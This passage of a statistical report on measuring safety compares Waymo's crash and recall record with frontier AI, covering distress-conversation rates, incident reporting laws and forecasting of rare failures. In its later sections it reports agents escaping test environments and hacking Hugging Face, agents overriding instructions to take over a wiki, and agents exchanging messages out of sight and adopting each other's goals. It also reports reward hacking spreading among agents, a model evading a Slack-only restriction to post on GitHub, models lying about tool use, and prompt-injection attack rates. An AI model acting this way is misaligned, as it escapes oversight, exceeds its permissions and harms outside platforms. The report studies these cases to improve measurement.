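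Many different beliefs fit the same ε and θ, so the method uses the one least favourable to the car. With a clean record, this means assuming that if the engineers are right, the rate is exactly ε, and if they are wrong, it is only just above p. A rate just above p is the bad case most likely to produce a clean record by luck. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then:

θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

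Take p as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and suppose the engineers think their car is ten times safer. Solving for 95% confidence gives the miles that the fleet must drive without a death:

| Engineers' confidence before testing (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Kalra and Paddock's test, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million miles. An assessor who starts 90% confident needs little more than a quarter of that, while one who starts at 50% needs slightly more than the full 275 million. The method's weakness is that someone who is already 95% confident needs no driving evidence at all, whether or not that confidence is justified.

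This is still better than leaving the prior belief unstated, because others can challenge θ. Evidence from earlier software versions could also be a reason to choose a higher or lower θ.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that naive attempts to be conservative can turn out too optimistic. Carelessly adapting the formula above after a death would lead to this error. Setting the good case at ε is pessimistic only while no one has died. After a death, a rate much lower than ε would fit the evidence worse than ε does, so assuming ε favours the car. The assessor then also needs a lower bound on the true rate.

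### New roads and conditions

Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers leave out freeway driving. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 (James, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*, 2025) and later offered freeway rides in five metropolitan areas.

Waymo's cars soon had trouble with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five that did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and began returning to freeways on June 25 with new software.

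The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Those three came just after another software update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

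California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). It also cited a car that had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. Its second freeway recall covered 4,488 cars, and the company was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

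According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and a spokesperson called them "largely isolated". Without the freeway mileage, one can't tell whether the June update made such entries rarer, but it didn't end them. The regulator had a good reason not to wait for a collision, since people may be working in these lanes.

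Millions of safe miles in cities could not rule this problem out. Suppose a fleet has 0.01 severe crashes per million miles on city streets, which is about Waymo's rate, and has driven 10 million freeway miles without one. By the rule of three, the freeway rate could be as high as 0.3. If freeways make up a fifth of its future driving, the overall rate could be as high as:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068

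That is nearly seven times the city rate. The true figure is probably much lower, but the city record doesn't show that.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers how to use the knowledge that a car has moved to a less stressful environment. Freeways seem less stressful for people, since the filmed volunteers crashed only about half as often per mile on them, but they may not be less stressful for software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment places on software, so a failure rate from one environment could not predict the rate in another. Waymo's closed-lane incidents suggest this is still a problem.

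A fleet can also meet unfamiliar conditions when its operator hasn't decided to change the service. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another recall, in November, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A fleet will meet floods and officers directing traffic more often as it serves more cities.

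### Failures that affect many cars at once

When thousands of cars run the same software, they may all misread the same road sign, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't spread to other drivers. The cars can also depend on the same remote staff, maps and phone networks.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the cars had to wait. A single car at a single broken light would probably have been fine, so a record of such isolated cases would not have predicted the blockage.

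Shared causes also make the usual intervals too narrow. The spring recall lists 13 cars that entered construction zones, but they did so on only three days, in groups of one, five and seven. If each day had a single cause, the overdispersion factor (the variance of the count divided by its mean, which is 1 for a Poisson count) is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by their total:

φ = (1² + 5² + 7²) ÷ 13 = 75 ÷ 13 = 5.8

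If the 13 events were independent, the 95% interval for the expected count would be 6.9 to 22.2. Adjusting for the dispersion factor φ, estimated at 5.8, multiplies the standard error by √5.8, or 2.4, and widens the interval to about 3.5 to 48. The 13 entries therefore contain about as much information as two independent ones (13 ÷ 5.8 = 2.2). The estimate of φ is rough because it comes from three days and the recall report mentions other events that it doesn't list.

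Clustering matters much less for large counts. Waymo's 182 injury crashes correspond to a reduction of 82%, with an interval of 79% to 85%. If those crashes were as clustered as the construction-zone entries, the interval would widen to 75% to 87%, but that much clustering is unlikely for crashes spread over years and several cities.

A bigger fleet doesn't necessarily make the estimated rate more certain. Suppose a shared fault affects 1% of the cars on a bad day, which is one car in a fleet of 100 and about 45 in a fleet of 4,488. The larger fleet records 45 times as many events, but they come in groups 45 times as large, so φ rises by the same factor and the relative uncertainty stays the same. Only more bad days, with separate causes, would narrow the interval. A bad day is also far worse for the larger fleet, even though its rate per mile is the same.

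*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative Bayesian method to tests that may not be independent. It adds a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous run failed. This helps an assessor who suspects that failures cluster but has seen too few failures to estimate φ.

### Inferring serious harm from minor events

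Serious crashes are rare, so one way to estimate their rate is to count minor ones and multiply by an assumed fixed ratio. The idea dates back to at least 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every major workplace injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury.

Waymo's record now contains enough crashes for a test. Human drivers in the places where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 1.61 crashes with an airbag deployment and 0.21 with a serious injury or death. Applying those ratios to Waymo's 182 injury crashes gives:

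| Outcome | Predicted from human ratios | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 78 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 10 | 3 |

The prediction for airbag crashes is almost exactly right. The prediction of 10 serious crashes is more than three times too high. If 10 were the true expected number, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing three or fewer. The ratio held for outcomes of similar severity but not for much rarer and more severe ones.

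This error was in Waymo's favour, probably because its cars avoid some of the things that make human crashes severe. Alcohol, for example, barely affects the overall crash rate but plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, so a fixed ratio would badly underestimate how many deaths ending drunk driving would prevent.

A fleet's past rate can also understate its risk. Cruise reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers while they had the fault that later made one of them drag a pedestrian.

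Near misses are more common than crashes, but it is harder to know what they imply. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn led to no collisions. The share of such incidents that end in a collision could still be as high as 24%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 incidents (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Drone sightings had the same problem, because nobody knew what share would end in a collision.

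Traffic researchers have a more careful approach, called extreme-value analysis, which estimates the ratio from the near misses themselves. They might measure the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it, and treat any gap of under a second as a near miss. A gap of zero is a collision. They then fit a curve to how far the gaps fall below one second and extend it to zero. In a common version, the chance that a near miss becomes a collision is:

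(1 + ξ ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the shortfalls, in seconds, and ξ sets how quickly the most extreme ones die away. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−1/σ). With σ at 0.2, small changes in ξ make a large difference:

| ξ | Collisions per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error on ξ is about 0.1, which is barely small enough to distinguish these cases. Given the uncertainty in both σ and ξ, the estimated number of collisions could be wrong by a factor of about six in either direction. With 10,000 near misses, the sampling error falls to about 20%. A large fleet whose sensors record every close approach could collect that many and estimate the number of collisions without waiting for crashes.

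Estimating collision rates from near misses works only if a collision is a more extreme version of the same event. That is plausible for two cars crossing at a junction, but much less so for a software fault that appears only in unusual situations. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg never classified her as a pedestrian, and the gaps it kept from other cars in ordinary traffic could not have revealed that failure in advance. The method also does not estimate how badly collisions hurt people. Cruise's car caused some of its victim's injuries by moving again after it had stopped, which no measurement of gaps before a collision would have predicted.

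## What is counted once frontier AI is in use

Self-driving cars have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. One could measure the use of frontier AI in users, messages, tasks or hours of unsupervised work, but developers publish few of these totals. As of the end of 2026, most available statistics are either rates that developers calculated from their private data or counts of incidents without a measure of exposure.

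### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

The best-known rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies this to roughly 800 million weekly users:

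0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

The yearly number of people is unknown. It would be 1.2 million if the same people had these conversations every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week.

OpenAI gave similar estimates for two other kinds of conversation and reported the effect of an October 2025 update to its model GPT-5. The last three columns show how much less often the updated model's responses fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. The automated-test figures are calculated from the pass rates before and after the update.

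| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Fewer poor responses: in use | In automated tests | As rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

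The first two rows measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. The 1.2 million people in the first row include those whom ChatGPT answered well. OpenAI also can't usually tell what happened to someone after a conversation, whereas a cancer registry records the cancers that a screening programme missed. There is no matched human benchmark either. Population surveys usually ask whether people have had suicidal thoughts in the past year, which can't be compared directly with what users type in one week.

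A check of ten million users would find about 15,000 with these signs, and the sampling error on that count would be below 1%. Errors by the software that detects the signs matter much more than sampling error. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If the software wrongly flags 0.05% of the users who show no such signs, and OpenAI's estimate doesn't correct for this, the true share would be 0.10%, or 800,000 people. If the software also misses half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.20%, or 1.6 million.

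OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, so a newer figure of 0.10% or 0.20% would not by itself show that users' distress had changed.

The reductions in poor responses are closer to a safety measure, but OpenAI reported a 65% fall in ordinary use without publishing the rate itself. If 10% of responses in the suicide-related conversations had been poor, the new rate would be 3.5%, and if 1% had been, it would be 0.35%. At one response a week for each of the 1.2 million people, those rates would mean 42,000 or 4,200 poor responses a week.

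Failure rates from tests can't fill this gap. After the update, the model failed 9% of the test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong. Applying that 9% to 1.2 million people would therefore produce an alarming number that nobody has measured. The same caution applies to any failure rate a developer reports from deliberately difficult pre-release tests.

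The three estimates of improvement also differ by about 50 percentage points, for psychosis and mania as well as for emotional reliance. Part of the reason is that the clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, while the other two estimates use the previous GPT-5 as the baseline. Clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of their ratings. All three estimates suggest fewer poor responses, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge and the baseline model.

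### Incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The public record of agents misbehaving grew quickly in 2026. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes an earlier incident, made public in September, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German wiki in May.

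On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would voluntarily disclose misaligned behaviour. OpenAI published six reports with it, covering the previous six months. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

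These counts don't give a rate. Six incidents would be a rate of 6 per million over a million agent runs, but 0.006 per million over a billion. The right denominator also depends on where the incident happened. The Hugging Face hack took place during an internal test, so the denominator should be the number of similar test runs. Dividing by all of ChatGPT's users would make the risk look far too small. Drone sightings couldn't be turned into a rate either, because nobody knew how many hours drones had spent near aircraft.

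It isn't clear what counts as one incident. The wiki takeover could be one event or several thousand. Counting it as one is better for estimating how often a new fault appears, because the agents probably shared a cause. But a count of one doesn't measure how much damage thousands of agents could do together.

The number of known incidents also depends on how well a company detects them. Suppose agents misbehave seriously 20 times in each of two periods, and the company detects half of the cases in the first period and 30% in the second. Its count falls from ten to six although the agents behave no better. This could become a practical problem. The European Commission has asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A count can also rise without any change in the models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports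 that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally, which could raise the number of incidents it finds.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on deliberate misuse, describing accounts they have banned for fraud, hacking or propaganda. A rise in bans could mean more abuse, better detection or a stricter policy. The reports are useful for learning what attackers try, but measuring how common misuse is would require the number of accounts examined and an estimate of how many abusers went undetected.

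### Collections built from news reports

The non-profit AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group news reports by event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles. Both cover many companies and kinds of harm, and neither relies on companies to report their own incidents.

Counts of AI incidents drawn from news reports depend on what journalists choose to cover. If 1,000 harmful events happen each year and the press reports 2% of them, a collection gains 20 entries. If a famous hack then interests editors more and they report 4% the next year, the collection gains 40, though the amount of harm is the same. Some harms rarely reach the press. For example, a private conversation that worsens someone's depression will usually stay private unless the person's family or a court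 makes it public.

Counting incidents by publication date can also be misleading. The German wiki incident happened in May but was reported in September, so this method would make September look more dangerous than it was. Incident collections help identify what can go wrong, but they can't show whether AI is becoming safer per task because they don't include the number of tasks.

### Legal duties to report

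California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to a California Assembly analysis. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers and members of the public submit reports through a confidential portal, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

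California does not have to publish anything about these incidents until January 1, 2027, when annual anonymised reports begin (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). The first report may leave out the year's best-known event, the Hugging Face hack. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack is not known to have hurt anyone.

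We could therefore conclude little from a zero in the first report. Suppose the law covers ten developers and none reports a critical incident in its first year. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per developer per year, or three a year among the ten. This assumes the developers detected and reported everything they should have.

OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information there. This fits the Hugging Face hack well, but it might not cover agents that take over a public wiki, which may hold no confidential information. The Governor's November recommendations, which are not yet law, would expand incident reporting and require independent testing.

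*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident-reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If the three states define incidents differently, or receive reports about the same incident, adding up their totals will not give a national count.

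The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty is already in force, and the European Commission has had new powers to oversee these developers since August 2026. Most duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, will not apply until December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

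The European threshold is also disputed. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the wiki takeover doesn't obviously meet it, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and serious property damage is hard to identify. OpenAI reported it anyway. It also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) considers that hack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A count of European filings would therefore partly reflect how OpenAI interprets an unclear rule.

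The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models goes further than the Act. Hennis points out that it calls for developers to consider near misses as well as serious incidents when they reassess risks. It also lists monitoring public forums as one way to find problems, which might have revealed the wiki takeover. Developers don't have to publish this information, though, so the code doesn't give outsiders a near-miss rate.

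The Commission itself apparently lacks a full count of incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. Even complete answers would not give an incident rate without a measure of use. The US crash-reporting order for automated cars left out mileage, and researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company published its mileage.

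### Insurance

Insurers could eventually provide a more independent record, as they did for Waymo, but AI policies are new and their coverage varies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Meanwhile, specialist cover is growing. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that covers losses when an AI product performs badly.

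None of this has yet produced a public claims record like Swiss Re's for Waymo. Swiss Re could compare Waymo with human drivers because nearly all American drivers must carry liability insurance, which covers similar harms for everyone. An AI agent's mistake could lead to a claim under a cyber, professional liability or general business policy, and the insurer may not record that AI was involved.

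Exclusions make insurance claims data harder to interpret. If half of all businesses lose their cover for AI mistakes, insurers will pay roughly half as many of these claims even if the mistakes are just as common. The businesses that buy special AI policies may also be unusually careful, because the insurer inspects their systems first, or unusually worried about a loss.

Early counts will also be small. An insurer with 200 policies and no claims in a year can rule out only claim rates above 1.5% per policy per year, with 95% confidence. A policy-year is also a crude unit of exposure, because one customer might use an agent to draft a few letters while another lets it approve thousands of payments.

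### What developers, regulators and insurers could disclose

The table lists the main gaps in each kind of statistic. "None" in the exposure column means the published counts have no usable denominator.

| Statistic | Published exposure | Matched human benchmark | Disclosure that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of distress in chats | Users and messages | None | Poor responses per million such conversations, and the detection software's error rates |
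| Agent incidents | None | None | Runs or hours, split by what the agent may do and how closely people supervise it |
| Banned accounts | None | None | Accounts examined, and an estimate of the abuse that goes undetected |
| Incidents in the news | None | None | Use of each product by country and month |
| Reports to regulators | None | None | Totals by type of incident, along with each developer's amount of use |
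| Insurance claims | None | Possibly claims for the same work done by people | Claims and policy-years, with a list of exclusions |

A human benchmark would take more work than publishing a denominator. To create one for conversations about distress, researchers could give the same conversations to ChatGPT, crisis-line volunteers and ordinary people, then have clinicians rate the answers without knowing who wrote them. OpenAI already had clinicians write ideal responses and rate its models, so it has part of what this study would need. The comparison with ordinary people matters because many users would otherwise have talked to a friend or to nobody.

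To set a baseline for AI agents, a company could give people the same tasks, permissions and monitoring, and record how often they commit a violation by going beyond what they were told to do. Suppose human contractors do this once in 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, an agent would need to complete about 300,000 tasks without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. A large developer could collect that many quickly. It would also have to publish its definition of a violation and let outsiders check a sample of the tasks it counted as free of violations.

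## Forecasting frontier AI failures from early use

Suppose a company's AI agent has completed 10 million sessions without causing severe harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million sessions. For the next billion sessions, that allows:

(3 ÷ 10 million) × 1 billion = 300 severe events

If a company's first 10 million sessions pass without a severe event, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 1% chance (10 ÷ 1,010) that the next billion will too. The calculation assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for AI agents.

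IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, set off moderate alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, and the monitor would have caught every case, the upper limit is one such case per 10 million runs, or 100 in the next billion.

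### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A clean test result treats every query as a simple pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also measured how close each query came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one query might produce 9,999 refusals and one set of harmful instructions. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their method has five steps:

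1. Draw a few hundred test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate p for each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
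5. Set S to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that traffic researchers use to estimate collisions from near misses. In the resulting forecast, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same amount. Suppose that p is 1 in a million for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, so each further step multiplies it by two-thirds:

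| Number of queries | p for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A model like this would almost certainly pass a test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries, but a million queries would probably include one that produces harmful instructions about once in every 15 tries. A harmful answer can also become likely when the risk from each query is small. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

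Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of these misses matter little because both the forecast and the true probability were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

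These tests mostly measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The method also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in those probabilities was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had yet led the model to choose the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

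In every test, the "deployment" was a larger set of computer-generated queries from the same source, at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users' queries differ from those in the test set.

### Rates that OpenAI predicted and then measured

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses was the forecast, which the researchers later compared with the share in real conversations with the new model, graded the same way.

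The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
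| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of 1.5-fold across several releases, which is impressive for behaviours that occur in well under 1% of responses. But five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

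A naive forecast that assumed no change from the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. It missed by more than a factor of two in seven categories, compared with five for the simulation, but its worst miss was about fivefold, compared with 21-fold for the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, which are the ones a developer would most want to know about.

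OpenAI registered only the first set of forecasts before release. It then improved the simulation and registered a new set before looking at the results. Neither set was significantly more accurate than using the previous model's rates as the forecast.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. When Williams and colleagues corrected for these, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could remove much of the error. Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. With 100,000 conversations from a public collection, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's private data.

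Simulation still can't reliably measure rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Jones and colleagues' method can extrapolate to rarer events, but they haven't checked it against real use.

### Attackers who adapt

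Unlike pedestrians or tumours, people who misuse AI search for weaknesses in the software, so a model's failure rate can rise after early use even if the model doesn't change. Suppose that one query in a million uses a trick that always gets past the model's safeguards. A billion queries would then produce 1,000 failures. If the trick spreads online until one query in 10,000 uses it, a billion queries would produce 100,000 failures.

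A low failure rate per attempt is also less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page), up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The improvement is useful, since about 55 tries would have given an attacker the same chance before, but automated attackers can easily make 1,000 tries.

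Counts of attacks can also change quickly. On September 22, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that no rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate of software patches had yet appeared. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Extrapolating from the summer's attack counts would have missed this rise. An NCSC official made a better forecast in September by reasoning about incentives. He expected such attacks to grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders.

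A sudden jump in reported attacks is also hard to interpret. Suppose a regulator usually receives 5 data breach reports a day, then receives 40 a day for two weeks. AI may have played a part in many of the breaches, but the count would include breaches with or without AI, and one flaw in a popular program can produce many reports at once. The eightfold rise would therefore not measure how much AI misuse had grown.

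The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, often with open models or illegally resold access. A developer's own records would not include attacks that use another company's model. The closest earlier parallel is the Reaper drone, whose accident rate did not predict how many the Air Force would lose once Iran began shooting them down.

### Agents that copy one another

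AI agents that work together can pick up bad behaviour from each other. Cars running the same software can share a fault, but they don't normally learn bad driving from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

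Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The overall rate therefore depends mainly on how many agents see a cheat:

10% see one: 0.10 × 94% + 0.90 × 4% = 13%

50% see one: 0.50 × 94% + 0.50 × 4% = 49%

A developer who had measured only the 7% could not have predicted either figure. 34% of agents still cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

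Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which puts its cheating rate in that situation below about 3.6%. How much cheating would spread in ordinary office work is still unknown.

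Agents have also influenced one another outside experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were meant to work separately but found ways to exchange messages, then shared discoveries and took on each other's goals. A forecast that assumed each run was independent would have excluded this kind of failure.

### New models, new tasks and events without precedent

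OpenAI's GPT-5.1 data cover only four weeks before the GPT-5.2 data begin. Williams and colleagues give real-use rates for nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, 27 comparisons in all. The median change was 1.5-fold, and 25 of the 27 were smaller than fourfold. The other two were increases in extremist content, of about 18-fold and sixfold. This content was so rare that chance may explain part of those increases.

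A newer model can be less safe than the one before it. In tests of agents writing software, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

A taxi does much the same task on every trip, but users can give an agent almost anything to do. An agent may also make hundreds of tool calls, each of which changes the files or websites it is working with. To simulate this safely, Williams and colleagues gave another model the original session, a copy of the code and past tool responses, and had it imitate the tools. A judging model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The simulation may therefore work for familiar coding tasks,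 but old sessions can't be used to predict how an agent will use a tool that did not yet exist.

The death rate for human drivers gave self-driving cars a safety benchmark before any were built. There is no comparable benchmark for thousands of AI agents jointly breaking into another company's systems. A forecaster could use the rate of break-ins by human hackers, but people work more slowly than AI agents and don't copy one another's methods within minutes.

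### The debate over gradual deployment

The best argument for releasing AI gradually is that real use exposes problems nobody thought to test for. A critical post in the newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of one such problem, which appeared during limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions, found one and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's evaluations had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access.

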